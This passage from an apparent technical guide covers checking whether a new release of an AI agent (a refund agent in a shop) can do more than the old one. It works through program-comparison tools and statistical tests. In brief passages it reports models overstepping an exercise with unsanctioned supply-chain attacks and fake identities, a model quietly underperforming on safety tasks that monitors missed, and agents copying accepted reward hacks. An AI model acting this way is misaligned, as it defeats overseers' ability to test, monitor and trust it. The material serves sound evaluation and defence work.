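They also showed ten variations of the scheduling example to nine language models, three times each. When the models judged one action at a time, eight approved every step. The exception, Kimi-K2.6, objected in 3 of 30 trials, but it also objected once to a harmless version. When the models saw both runs together, eight spotted the problem every time, and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17 of 30 trials. The researchers also examined the published designs of six existing guards and found none that compares runs. They didn't run those guards, so this finding doesn't show how well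 the software works.

The scheduling agent tested for this leak, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, didn't leak in 80 trials. The theorem shows that a certain kind of guard would miss this kind of leak, but it doesn't predict how often real agents cause it.

An operator can compare runs before release even if that is impractical afterwards. The shop could give version 2 pairs of test tickets that differ only in a payment record detail the agent shouldn't disclose. If the agent's emails differ consistently between the two tickets in each pair, that detail is influencing what the agent tells people.

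None of this requires an attacker. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes a case with competing agents in which a monitor missed harm because an agent caused it through an authorised action. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) explains how to build tests for similar behaviour. The tester starts with a task that takes two to five tool calls, then offers the agent extra tools that would be plausible next steps but exceed what the user asked for. One version of the instructions states only the goal, and the other explicitly forbids the extra actions. Whenever a release adds a tool, the shop could use this method to check whether the agent starts using the new tool on tasks that don't need it.

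### Why these methods raise false alarms

A route in a graph shows that data could travel between two points, but not that it will. The scaffold might clear the agent's memory between reading a payment record and writing an email, or a filter might remove card numbers from everything the agent sends. If the graph leaves out these details, it will include routes that the data can't take. In a large company with many agents and shared folders, almost everything may appear connected to everything else.

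More detailed tracking reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In taint tracking, a program labels data from a sensitive source and follows the label through each step. It can then block only the emails that contain labelled data, instead of every email from an agent that can read payment records. Pandey and colleagues note that this still causes some false alarms. It also misses the scheduling leak, because the assistant never copies the confidential reason into its message. To catch that leak, the program would have to treat everything the agent writes after reading a sensitive record as potentially affected by it.

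Such a rule would stop the refund agent from doing its job. Suppose version 2 reads a payment record to confirm that a customer has paid, then emails the customer to say the refund is on its way. The program would block that email along with any real leak. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that whether a call is permitted should depend on the task, the data and the timing, as well as on whether the agent can reach the tool. But Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that writing those conditions can take a lot of human judgement.

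The shop could avoid some of the conflict by giving the agent less information. A small program could read the payment record and return only "paid" or "not paid", so the agent would never see a card number or an address. The graph would still show a route from crm/payments/ to outside addresses, because the answer comes from the payment record. A reviewer would have to decide whether disclosing it is acceptable, and revisit the decision if a later release lets the program return anything more.

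## Comparing the agent's code

The refund agent's €50 limit is in the scaffold's code, not in its tool definitions or permissions. Version 2 changes that code:

```python
# Version 1
def needs_signoff(prices):
    return sum(prices) > 50

# Version 2
def needs_signoff(prices):
    return any(price > 50 for price in prices)
```

Here `prices` lists the price in euros of each item in an order. Version 1 compares the total with 50, while version 2 compares each price separately. If a customer returns two items at €30 each, version 1 sends the €60 refund to a person, but version 2 pays it straight away. A colleague who skims the change could miss this difference and take version 2 for a tidier way to write the same limit.

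Software tools can find such cases by comparing what two pieces of code do. Some can also prove that no such case exists, though mostly for small programs.

### Comparing behaviour instead of text

*Semantic Diff* (Jackson and Ladd, 1994) describes an early tool that compares two versions of a procedure (a named block of code) and reports how their observable inputs and outputs differ. If a programmer only renames some local variables, the tool reports no visible effect, whereas a text comparison marks every line that uses them. After a preliminary experiment on changes to a large real-time system, Jackson and Ladd thought the approach looked practical.

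Their tool summarised each version by listing which inputs each output depends on, but not how. In both versions of the refund check, the answer depends on the prices, so the two lists would match and the tool would report no difference.

Differential symbolic execution, which Person, Dwyer and colleagues (2008) introduced, compares more detailed summaries. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols such as a and b instead of actual numbers. Where the code branches, it follows both branches and records the condition for taking each one. The summary of a version is then a list of conditions and results. For an order of two items priced a and b, the refund check gives:

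| Version | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + b ≤ 50 | Pay |
| 1 | a + b > 50 | Ask a person |
| 2 | a ≤ 50 and b ≤ 50 | Pay |
| 2 | a > 50 or b > 50 | Ask a person |

To find a widening, a solver looks for an order that version 2 pays and version 1 sends to a person:

a ≤ 50 ∧ b ≤ 50 ∧ a + b > 50

Two items at €30 each satisfy this, and so do two at €50. The amount at risk grows with the number of items, so ten items at €50 each would give an unapproved refund of €500.

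The opposite search, for an order that only version 1 pays, has no solution if prices can't be negative. But if the shop records vouchers as negative items, a €55 item with a €10 voucher is a solution. The order comes to €45, and version 1 pays it while version 2 sends it to a person. The reviewer therefore has to specify for the solver which inputs can occur.

*Generalized Abstract Symbolic Summaries* (Person and Dwyer) attributes much of the effort of rechecking whole programs after small edits to imprecise text comparison. Symbolic execution has trouble with loops because each extra iteration adds more paths. A loop over the items in an order can run any number of times, so a tool that simply follows paths has to stop at some number of items and leave longer orders unchecked.

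A team that writes its scaffold in Python can already try this kind of search. CrossHair's *The Details* documents a command, diffbehavior, that uses a solver to look for arguments on which two functions behave differently. In its example, two functions that both seem to delete one element from a list differ when the position is −1. Finding no difference doesn't prove that the functions are equivalent, and *The Details* recommends checking the smallest piece of logic possible. Because the tool runs the code and may pass it any arguments, the shop should give it the function that decides whether a refund needs sign-off and should not let it run the one that sends the money.

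### Proving that two versions behave alike

Regression verification replaces the search with a proof that covers every input. Strichman and Godlin, in *Regression Verification*, modelled the idea on regression testing, which checks that a new version still gives the old version's outputs. They argued that programmers can't realistically write a full formal description of what a large program should do. Regression verification doesn't require one, because the old version takes its place.

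Proving anything about two whole programs at once is hard, so the method breaks the job into pairs of procedures. Godlin and Strichman (2008), in *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures*, set out the logic, which works roughly like this:

1. Rewrite every loop as a procedure that calls itself.
2. Match each procedure in the old version with its counterpart in the new one.
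3. Inside each pair, replace matching calls with the same unknown function, U. The proof may assume only that U returns equal results when it receives equal arguments.
4. Prove that the two bodies, which now contain no loops or real calls, return equal results for every input.

*Methods to Improve Completeness of Regression Verification* (Veitsman, 2016) illustrates this with two functions that find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, a and b. Both functions call themselves, but they use different variable names and arrange their steps differently. After step 3, both return a if b is zero and U(b, a mod b) otherwise, where "a mod b" is the remainder when a is divided by b. Their results are therefore equal, whatever U is.

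The argument is a form of induction, so it isn't circular to assume that the inner calls agree when proving that the outer ones do. The innermost call makes no further calls, so we can prove that it agrees without the assumption. The call around it then agrees too, and so on outwards. If either version runs forever on some input, there is no innermost call, so the result applies only to inputs on which both versions finish. Godlin and Strichman give a separate rule for proving that two versions finish on the same inputs.

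RVT, the tool that Veitsman worked on, starts with procedures that call no others, then moves up to the procedures that call them. Once it has proved the old and new versions of a procedure equivalent, it can treat both as the same unknown function wherever other code calls them. The effort therefore depends mostly on how much has changed, not on the size of the whole program.

Suppose the shop's developer had only swapped the order of the two branches in the refund rule. The old code reads "if the total is above €50, ask a person, otherwise pay", and the new code reads "if the total is at most €50, pay, otherwise ask a person". A text comparison marks every line as changed. Both versions add up the prices, so the tool can replace each sum with the same unknown total, T, in its proof. The old code pays unless T > 50, and the new code pays if T ≤ 50. These conditions are equivalent for every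 number T, so the edit passes and no one needs to review whether it widens what the agent can do.

Version 2's actual change fails because it no longer uses the total. The tool has to model addition here. If it treated the total as unknown, it might produce an impossible counterexample, such as two €10 items that total €500.

The method can also fail on versions that are equivalent. In another of Veitsman's examples, two functions add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, but one adds a single number per call and the other adds two. For n = 3, the first gives 3 + U(2) and the second gives 3 + 2 + U(1). Both equal 6, but what is known about U isn't enough to prove that they match. Veitsman deals with this case by expanding one function's calls further than the other's before comparing the functions. A scaffold that began handling two tool requests per turn instead of one would cause the same kind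 of mismatch.

A bigger problem in reviewing releases is that most are meant to change something. Strichman and Godlin leave a person to decide whether each counterexample is a bug or an intended change. They also warn that one edit can produce an exponential number of counterexamples, far too many to approve one at a time. And once a procedure behaves differently, the tool can't treat the old and new versions as the same unknown function when it checks the code that calls them, so that check may fail too, and so on all the way up the program.

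### Proving only that the new version does no more

A reviewer looking for a widening doesn't need the two versions to be equivalent. *SymDiff* (Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2012) describes a tool that checks whether two programs are equivalent and displays differences in their behaviour. The tool works on Boogie, an intermediate language into which other programs can translate C, C# and the machine code of ordinary PCs. *Differential Assertion Checking* (Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues, 2013) uses SymDiff for a less demanding test.

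An assertion is a condition that a programmer expects to hold at a certain point in the code, such as "this amount is not negative". Checking every assertion in a program usually produces many false warnings, because the checker doesn't know what the surrounding code guarantees. Differential assertion checking reports only cases in which the old version passes and the new one fails. A new version is acceptable if, for every input x,

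ok₁(x) ⇒ ok₂(x)

where ok₁ and ok₂ mean that the old and new versions finish without breaking an assertion. The test ignores faults that were already there, and it allows any change that breaks no assertion.

Lahiri and colleagues also made this test usable when nobody has written suitable assertions. Before each memory access, they insert the assertion Valid(p), where p is the location being accessed and Valid is an unknown condition. Valid could be true of exactly the locations that the old version uses, so the new version is guaranteed to pass only if it uses no others. A proof therefore shows that the new version accesses no memory that the old one didn't. This is the subset test from the start of the review, applied to memory instead of emails and refunds.

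The example is a short C program that copies text until the text ends or the destination is full. One version checks for the end of the text first, and the other checks for space first. The order matters because C stops evaluating conditions joined by "and" as soon as one is false. If the destination has no space, the version that checks for space first stops there, while the other has already read a character that may be outside the memory it is allowed to read. SymDiff proves that moving the space check to the front adds no memory access, and finds a counterexample for the opposite edit.

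The same can happen in a scaffold. If one of two conditions in an approval rule contacts an outside fraud-checking service, swapping the conditions can change which customers' details go to that service. The reordered refund rule was safe because comparing a total with 50 has no outside effect.

### Treating the model as an unknown function

The call to the model is the one call in the scaffold that no program verifier can usefully analyze. Regression verification may offer a way around this, because it already replaces matching calls with the same unknown function. The papers above deal with ordinary programs, so their methods still need testing on real agent scaffolds.

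An unknown function is guaranteed to return equal answers only to equal prompts. If a release changes the prompt, the proof can't assume that the two versions get the same answer, and it will usually fail. Lahiri and colleagues' technique for random choices helps here. It gives both versions the same arbitrary list of choices, as if the list were an input. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats the responses of outside functions that both versions call as part of the input.

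For an agent, let w be a list of model answers, one for each turn. Let x be everything else that comes from outside, including the ticket, the tools' responses and the decisions of human approvers. If E₁(x, w) and E₂(x, w) are the sets of effects that the old and new scaffolds produce, the requirement is

E₂(x, w) ⊆ E₁(x, w) for every x and w

The list w can contain any text, so a proof would cover every answer that any model could give, including answers that an attacker obtains by hiding instructions in an email. It would show that the new scaffold gives the model no authority that it lacked under the old one, but it would not rule out a gain in competence.

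Agents run in a loop that can take any number of turns. Godlin and Strichman have a rule for programs that, like operating systems, keep reading inputs and producing outputs, perhaps forever. It requires matching procedures to read the same number of inputs and to produce the same outputs and calls in the same order. A reviewer looking for a widening can relax this rule. The proof has to show that if both scaffolds start a turn in the same state and receive the same answer from the model, they end the turn in the same state and the new scaffold has no effect in that turn that the old one doesn't. The next turn then also starts from matching states, so the result holds for runs of any length.

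This proof fails for the refund agent. One counterexample is an order with two €30 items, where the model requests a refund that the approver would refuse. The old scaffold sends the request to the approver and pays nothing, while the new one pays €60, which is not among the old scaffold's effects.

Sometimes a reviewer will want to allow small differences. Lahiri and colleagues let the user add rules about Valid, for instance that if one position in a block of memory is allowed, every earlier position is too. The shop could similarly add a rule that if the agent may pay a customer €40, it may also pay that customer less. A release that deducted a €5 return fee from refunds would then pass.

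The requirement will cause some false alarms. If version 2 renamed the refund tool from pay_refund to refund, a model answer using the new name would produce a payment in the new scaffold and an error in the old one. The proof would fail even though the agent could do nothing new. To avoid this, the reviewer would have to translate new names into old ones before passing the answers to the old scaffold.

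The proof has a more serious weakness when a tool is very general. If both scaffolds let the model run any command on a computer, they run the same command when given the same answer, so the proof passes. But the command's effect depends on what else is on that computer and which accounts it can use. For such an agent, comparing the permissions around the scaffold matters more than comparing its code.

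### How large a program the tools can handle

The proofs work best on short pieces of code. Lahiri and colleagues tried differential assertion checking on seven small examples, most of them 20 to 50 lines of C. Each example had one version with a known memory error and another with the fix. The tool proved that none of the seven fixes added a memory access, and only one proof needed the researchers to supply a fact by hand.

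They also looked for a common kind of crash in 127 versions of seven programs of 306 to 9,128 lines. They followed each loop for only two rounds, so the test could miss errors that appear in later rounds. Checking the new versions alone produced warnings in 110 of the 127. Comparing them with the old versions reduced this to 50. Also assuming that called procedures never caused new failures reduced it to 22, but this assumption can hide real errors. A more exact method, which copied the body of every called procedure into its caller, ran out of memory on the largest program.

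Another test used sample device drivers from two versions of Windows, between which programmers had edited 31 procedures. SymDiff proved 16 of them equivalent to their old versions, again following loops for only two rounds. That would have left a reviewer with 15 to study.

More recent tools still leave many comparisons undecided. *PASDA* (2023) presents a tool for Java and tests it on 141 pairs of programs, 73 of them equivalent. The tool classified 61% to 74% of the pairs correctly, with time limits from ten seconds to an hour. When it can't prove an answer, it gives a best guess, which was right for 55% to 85% of the undecided pairs that differed. These guesses may help a reviewer decide where to look first, but they aren't accurate enough to justify approving a release.

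Charalambous and colleagues tried to get further by having a language model write part of the proof. Their tool uses contracts, statements of what a procedure guarantees. A contract needs to cover only what the calling code relies on. For example, if an update corrects the height of a box but the caller reads only its width, the contract can leave the height out. The language model proposes a contract, and a conventional checker rejects it if it is wrong about the old code, so a mistake by the model can't produce a false proof.

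Without contracts, the tool reached a verdict on 70 of 272 pairs of C programs. It never wrongly reported a pair as equivalent. It reported differences in 14 pairs that the benchmark listed as equivalent, though some of these were errors in the benchmark. Contracts from the best of three language models raised the number of verdicts to 106, but 25 of the 36 extra verdicts were false alarms. The other 11 correctly identified real differences, so the contracts helped the tool find changes but didn't help it clear any harmless ones. The language models will probably improve, but the tool also requires both versions of a procedure to accept the same arguments, which rules out many ordinary edits.

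When a proof isn't feasible, a team can run both versions on the same inputs and compare what they do. Kling's translated browser engine had to pass this kind of test by reproducing the old engine's output byte for byte. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) uses the approach to check security patches that AI systems write. It runs the faulty program and the patched one on inputs that never crashed the faulty program, and reports any difference in what the two write to memory.

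One of the patches studied was for OpenSC, a program that works with smart cards. It was meant to reject certain invalid names, but a misplaced "not" made it reject every valid name as well. The patched program no longer crashed and still passed the project's tests. Running it beside the old version on any valid name shows the mistake.

Across 251 patches that wrongly changed behaviour, this kind of comparison raised the share caught from 6% to 64%. The share was 79% when a language model proposed inputs to reveal the differences, but a model can propose inputs that don't show one. The comparison also flagged some of the official fixes, because their developers had deliberately changed how the program treated other inputs. Sarker and Lahiri recommend that a developer look at every difference. For a release review, the shop could reduce that work by recording only emails, payments and file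 accesses, and ignoring effects that no longer occur.

These results are a good reason to keep an agent's limits in small, separate functions, unless the shop moves them into an access policy. The refund check is two lines long and has no side effects, so several of these tools could handle it. If the same rule were spread through thousands of lines of code that also build prompts and contact servers, probably none of the tools could handle it.

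### Comparing what software libraries can do

Most of the code in a scaffold usually comes from libraries that other people maintain. Proving how all of it behaves is unrealistic, but a much coarser comparison takes little effort. In 2023 Google released Capslock, a free tool for programs written in Go. It starts from the functions in Go's standard library that do something sensitive, such as opening a file, connecting to a network or starting another program. It then finds which packages can reach those functions, directly or through their dependencies, and lists each resulting capability with an example chain of calls.

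Capslock can save this list and compare it with the list for a later version. If an update to a date-formatting library adds network access, the comparison shows it, even if the new code is in a dependency of a dependency. A reviewer can then ask why the library needs that access.

Capslock's categories are about as coarse as the lists of abilities that Huang and colleagues' scanner produces for MCP servers, so it too would miss a change like the one in the fake Postmark package. It would also miss version 2's refund check, since paying €60 uses the same functions as paying €40. Capslock reads the code without running it, so it may list a chain of calls that could never happen in practice.

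Many scaffolds are written in Python or JavaScript, where this analysis is harder. A program in those languages can use text it receives while running to choose which function to call, so the possible calls are often not visible in the code. A team can limit the damage by running the agent where it can contact only approved network addresses, which works whatever the libraries contain.

### Comparing two models by proof

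Researchers have also proved things about pairs of neural networks. ReluDiff, which Brandon Paulsen, Jingbo Wang and Chao Wang presented in 2020, takes two networks, f₁ and f₂, with the same structure but slightly different weights. This happens, for example, when a developer rounds the weights to save memory. The tool tries to prove that

|f₁(x) − f₂(x)| < ε

for every input x in a chosen range, where ε is the largest acceptable difference. Calculating the possible outputs of each network separately would give a poor answer. If both outputs could lie anywhere between 0 and 10, the difference might seem to be as large as 10. ReluDiff instead goes through both networks together, layer by layer, and keeps track of how far apart each pair of matching neurons can be. For networks that are nearly the same, this gives much tighter limits.

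The networks in these tests were tiny compared with language models. Those for avoiding aircraft collisions had 300 hidden neurons each, and the largest network, for recognising handwritten digits, had about 4,000. Successors such as NeuroDiff and VeryDiff are faster but were also tested mainly on small networks for similar tasks. The smaller Llama 3.1 model, itself modest in size, has about 459,000 neurons in one type of layer alone, plus other components that are harder to analyse.

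Even a tool that could handle a large language model wouldn't give a reviewer the answer they need. A new model is supposed to give different answers, so an attempt to prove that it matches the old one would normally fail. Such a proof would be more useful for a rounded copy of the same model, but a small numerical difference can still change which of two nearly tied tokens the model chooses. If that token is the first digit of a refund, a €30 refund can become €80.

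Proving that the new model's possible answers are a subset of the old one's would not help either. With ordinary random sampling, a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. Both models can in principle produce any tool call, so the subset test passes without revealing any difference between them. The models differ in how often they produce a particular call, which the shop can estimate only by running both versions many times.

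## Testing whether the new version does more

Most pre-release tests look for things the new version does worse. A test for widening also has to look for things it does more, even when they make the agent seem better at its job.

Since either model could in principle produce any tool call, the subset test needs a cut-off. The shop might count an effect as part of a version's reach only if it happens in more than 1 in 10,000 cases. The reach then widens when an effect's rate rises past that cut-off. If an effect already above the cut-off becomes more common, the reach stays the same, but the shop still needs to know because it approved the agent based on the old rate.

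### How a new model does more with the same permissions

A new model can succeed where the old one failed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test in which three OpenAI models had to find and exploit a route through it without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the other one. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6.2 Astra in an agent on such a network could greatly widen the agent's reach, even if its permissions stayed the same.

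AISI switched off the cyber safeguards of all three models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. So the result is good evidence of greater competence, but it doesn't show that the public version could break into a real company.

A new model can also attempt things that the old one did not. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which the models were supposed only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. GPT-6 Astra went outside the exercise and attacked software that other people depend on more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers. Language models simulated the whole scenario, so the attacks harmed nobody.

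Smaller changes of this kind happen in ordinary work. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, asked successive versions of Claude Opus to write a Rust program from a prompt containing 28 tests. Versions 4, 4.1 and 4.5 wrote working code but left out all the tests, while version 4.6 kept all 28. Since all four versions could write the program, the update had changed how the model tended to handle the tests rather than how well it could program.

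Both kinds of change could affect the refund agent. Suppose a fraudster emails the agent and asks it to find twelve old orders and refund each one. The old model might lose track after the third order, while the new one might finish the list. Or suppose the shop's policy forbids refunds more than 30 days after delivery, but the scaffold doesn't check the date. Both models can pay a late refund, but the new one might do so more often when a customer pleads.

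### What to record

Recording only a pass or fail for each case hides most of these differences. The shop should run both versions against copies of its mail and payment servers that log every request, so that the record doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

| What to record | Example | What a difference may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted actions | A blocked call to read crm/payments/ | The agent would do this if a later release allowed it |
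| Completed actions | A refund paid | The agent has a new effect, or an old one is more common |
| Arguments | The amount, the order number, the "cc" field | The agent uses an approved tool in a new way |
| Destinations | Every address and account the agent sent something to | Data or money goes somewhere new |
| Refusals | The agent declines a late refund | Fewer refusals may mean more unwanted effects |
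| Requests for approval | The agent passes a refund to a person | Fewer requests mean that people check less |

For each case, a program can list the effects that appear only in the new version's log. It should also count half-finished actions separately. If the old model started a forbidden task and failed while the new one finished it, counting attempts alone would miss the difference in effects.

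Effects that nobody thought to list, like ChatGPT's flattery, need a more open-ended search.

### Giving both versions the same chance

Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a model can do, such as by rewriting prompts, adding tools, or allowing more attempts or time. If the shop puts more of this work into one version than the other, the comparison partly measures the shop's effort.

The prompt alone can have a very large effect. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, built four office agents, all on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With their first prompts, the agents passed between 0% and 90% of the tests that were later used to improve those prompts. After an AI coding agent revised the prompts a few times, 11 of 12 runs on the original specifications passed all of these tests.

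Other text that the scaffold loads also affects how well a system performs. Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, studied agents that rewrite their own "skills" (stored instructions and code) while the model, GPT-5.1, stays the same. In one long series of tasks, the agent finished with 47.6% accuracy on its old tasks when its edits were unfiltered, and 59.0% when they were filtered.

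If the shop has spent six months adjusting its prompts to the old model and tries the same prompts on the new one for an afternoon, the new model will probably look weaker than it is. Users and attackers will keep trying prompts after the release, and some will find effective ones that the shop missed. If the shop instead carefully tunes its prompts only for the new version, it may raise a false alarm by reporting an effect as new when the old model could have produced it with equal help.

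The shop should therefore run two comparisons. One tests each version as customers will use it, with its real prompts and safeguards. The other tests the limits of each model, with the same number of attempts, budget and amount of prompt-writing for both.

Even with equal testing effort, a low score can understate what a model could do, because the model may hold back. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect this.

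The two versions also need the same surroundings, including the contents of any memory or shared folder. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models to see whether agents copy each other's cheating, meaning tricking an automatic check instead of doing the task. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. On a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those that had seen an empty record. If the shop tests version 2 with a clean memory and then gives it version 1's notes, the shop hasn't tested the system it is releasing.

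### Comparing matched cases

Suppose the shop changes only the model and keeps everything else from version 1. It writes 400 cases in which a customer asks for a refund after the 30-day limit, and gives each case to both models. The results are:

| | New model follows the policy | New model breaks the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model follows the policy** | 383 | 12 |
| **Old model breaks the policy** | 2 | 3 |

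In 386 cases the two models did the same thing, so those cases don't help to show which model breaks the policy more often. McNemar's test, a standard method for matched pairs, uses only the 14 cases in which they differed. If both models were equally likely to break the policy, each of the 14 would be like a coin toss, with the new model as likely as the old one to be at fault. The probability that the new model would be at fault in 12 or more of them is

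p = [C(14,12) + C(14,13) + C(14,14)] / 2¹⁴ = (91 + 14 + 1) / 16,384 ≈ 0.006

where C(14,12) is the number of ways to choose 12 cases out of 14. The test is one-sided because the shop is asking only whether the new model breaks the policy more. A result this lopsided would be rare by chance, so the shop has good evidence of an increase. The old model broke the policy in 5 cases and the new one in 15, a rise of 2.5 percentage points. With 10,000 such requests a day, that would be about 250 extra late refunds.

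Testing both models on the same cases makes the test more sensitive, because some customers' stories are more persuasive than others and matching removes that source of chance variation. If the shop had compared the totals of 5 and 15 as though they came from unrelated sets of cases, p would be about 0.02.

One run per case is enough for this test, but it can't show which individual cases have changed, because answers can vary from run to run. How much they vary depends on the model. Jacopin found that, at temperature 0, Mistral Medium gave 50 different outputs in 50 runs of the same prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same one every time. To study a particular case, the shop has to run it several times on both versions. It shouldn't treat five runs of 400 cases as 2,000 separate cases, because five answers to one customer's story are less informative than answers to five different stories.

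Testing many effects at once also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the shop tests 20 unrelated effects and counts any p below 0.05 as a finding, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when nothing has changed. A common correction compares the smallest of the 20 p-values with 0.05/20, or 0.0025. If the smallest were the 0.006 for late refunds, they would no longer count as a finding. The shop can avoid much of this loss in ability to detect real changes by naming the few effects it cares most about before it runs the tests.

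A single event can matter more than a p-value. Suppose the new model emails a payment record to a stranger in one case out of 400 and the old model never does. McNemar's test gives p = 0.5, which is far from significant, but the log is proof that the new version can do it. The old version might be able to do it too, and the shop can investigate that by running the old model on the same case many more times.

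### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose that neither model does anything forbidden in 400 runs. If a model does something forbidden at a rate r, the chance of seeing no such event in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, usually called the 95% upper limit:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 400 runs, r is about 0.75%. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 cases a day could take the forbidden action about 75 times a day and still have had a reasonable chance of passing all 400 runs.

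The shop would need about 30,000 clean runs to exclude a rate above 1 in 10,000. In *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), 100 runs of simple agents cost about 29 cents, so 30,000 would cost about $86. But the paper puts a single run of a complex agent on a leading model at $5 to $15, so 30,000 of those would cost at least $150,000. The test cases would also have to resemble those the agent will meet in use. If nobody would accept an effect even once a day, the shop will usually do better to remove the permission than to keep testing.

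Rehan recommends running each high-risk test 50 times and accepting no failures, but didn't try this in the paper. Even with no failures in 50 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 5.8%. Fifty runs are a reasonable check that a safeguard basically works, but they can't show that failures are rare.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

A new version may be able to do more than the old one even if a test finds no statistically significant difference between them. A small test can miss a large difference, and a release team that wanted to pass could run fewer cases.

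Another new model might break the refund policy in 4 of 400 cases where the old model doesn't, while the old model breaks it in 1 case where the new one doesn't. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.19, so the difference isn't significant. The estimated rise is 0.75 percentage points, with an upper limit of about 1.7 points by a standard approximation. The data are compatible with no change, but also with about 170 extra late refunds in every 10,000 requests.

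A non-inferiority test, a method that medical researchers use to compare a new drug with an old one, puts the burden of proof the other way round. Before seeing any results, the shop chooses a margin, the largest increase it would tolerate. The new version passes only if

upper limit of (new rate − old rate) < margin

The model above doesn't pass with a margin of 0.5 points, because its upper limit is 1.7. Testing fewer cases now makes passing harder, because it raises the upper limit.

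This takes many more cases. If the two models are equally likely to break the policy but differ on 1.25% of cases by chance, the shop needs about 3,100 matched cases to have an 80% chance of passing. The shop also has to choose the margin by judging how much harm is acceptable, which it can't work out with statistics. It may accept 50 more late refunds in 10,000 requests, but it probably wouldn't accept any payment records being sent to strangers.

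### Stopping early and comparing whole runs

AgentAssay, which appeared in March 2026, is a set of tools meant to make repeated tests of agents affordable. Bhardwaj calculates that 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 with a complex agent. A sequential test can save money by checking the evidence after every run and stopping when there is enough.

Suppose an agent should pass 90% of its runs, and the team wants to know if the rate has fallen to 80%. The test keeps a running score. Each passed run adds log(0.8/0.9), or −0.12, because a pass is less likely if the agent has got worse. Each failed run adds log(0.2/0.1), or 0.69. If the team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real fall, the agent passes the test when the score drops to −2.25 and fails it when the score reaches 2.89. An agent that never fails a run passes the test after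 20 runs.

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models acting as shopping, customer support and programming agents. In the comparison of testing methods, the sequential test needed 22 runs instead of a fixed 100. It always stopped at the same point because every run passed.

The saving depends on looking for a large change. After 22 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 13%. That many runs may be enough for a team worried about a ten-point drop in quality, but it is far too few to find a rare forbidden action. For such actions, the shop saves money only if one appears, because it can then stop testing.

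AgentAssay also compares "behavioural fingerprints". Each fingerprint is a list of numbers describing one run, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it met errors and what it cost. A statistical test then checks whether the average fingerprints of two versions differ by more than chance would explain. Bhardwaj reports that this test detected 86% of changes, while pass-or-fail tests detected none.

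Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The agents passed every run, so there were no failures for the pass-or-fail tests to detect. Bhardwaj also hadn't planted any faults, and experiments that do so were still in preparation. Without a known change to look for, it is hard to say whether the fingerprints detected anything a reviewer would care about.

The claim of 100% savings also needs care, because AgentAssay achieves it by analysing recordings of earlier runs, and a new version has none yet. Bhardwaj acknowledges this but notes that a team can still reuse the old version's recordings, which halves the work.

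AgentAssay mainly measures lost quality, because its main test checks whether the pass rate has fallen. Fingerprints are somewhat closer to measuring reach, because an agent's fingerprint changes when it starts using a different tool. But AgentAssay records each step's action, tool, output and cost, with no separate entry for the arguments. If version 2 of the refund agent copied a stranger into a reply, it would still call the same tool the same number of times.

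Its rule for release decisions does avoid the mistake of treating every non-significant difference as a pass. Such a difference passes only if the test had enough runs to detect a drop of the chosen size, and otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive". The choice of size matters a great deal, though. In Bhardwaj's examples it is 10 percentage points, and under that rule the late refunds, which rose by 2.5 points, would also be inconclusive, even though the evidence for the rise is strong.

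### Checking that old behaviour survives

Several other methods test whether an update has broken something. They are useful to a release team, and parts of them can help find updates that let a system do more, but their headline scores don't measure how much the system can do.

In the Self-Regression-Test method, from November 2026, a language model writes eight tests for each of an agent's skills, based on earlier successful and failed runs. Some tests check the answer, and some check the steps, such as whether the agent removed duplicates before ranking its results. Others fail if the agent repeats a mistake from an earlier run. When the agent proposes an edit to the skill, a program runs the tests and accepts the edit, sends it back for repair or restores the old version.

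Yi and colleagues tested the method on 600 edits they had prepared, half of them harmful. It wrongly rejected 8% of the harmless edits (about 24) and accepted 11% of the harmful ones (about 33). It did a little worse on 150 edits that agents had proposed in ordinary use. It did much worse on irreversible actions, where its F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines false alarms and misses) fell from 0.90 to 0.61. Sending an email and paying a refund are both hard to reverse, so the method is weakest on the actions where a mistake could harm the shop most.

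"Harmful" here means that the agent got worse at its old tasks. An edit that left every old task working but also let the agent export customer records would pass, unless an earlier failure had led to a test for that. Tests against past mistakes come closest to checking whether the agent can do more than before, but they can't cover an effect that has never happened.

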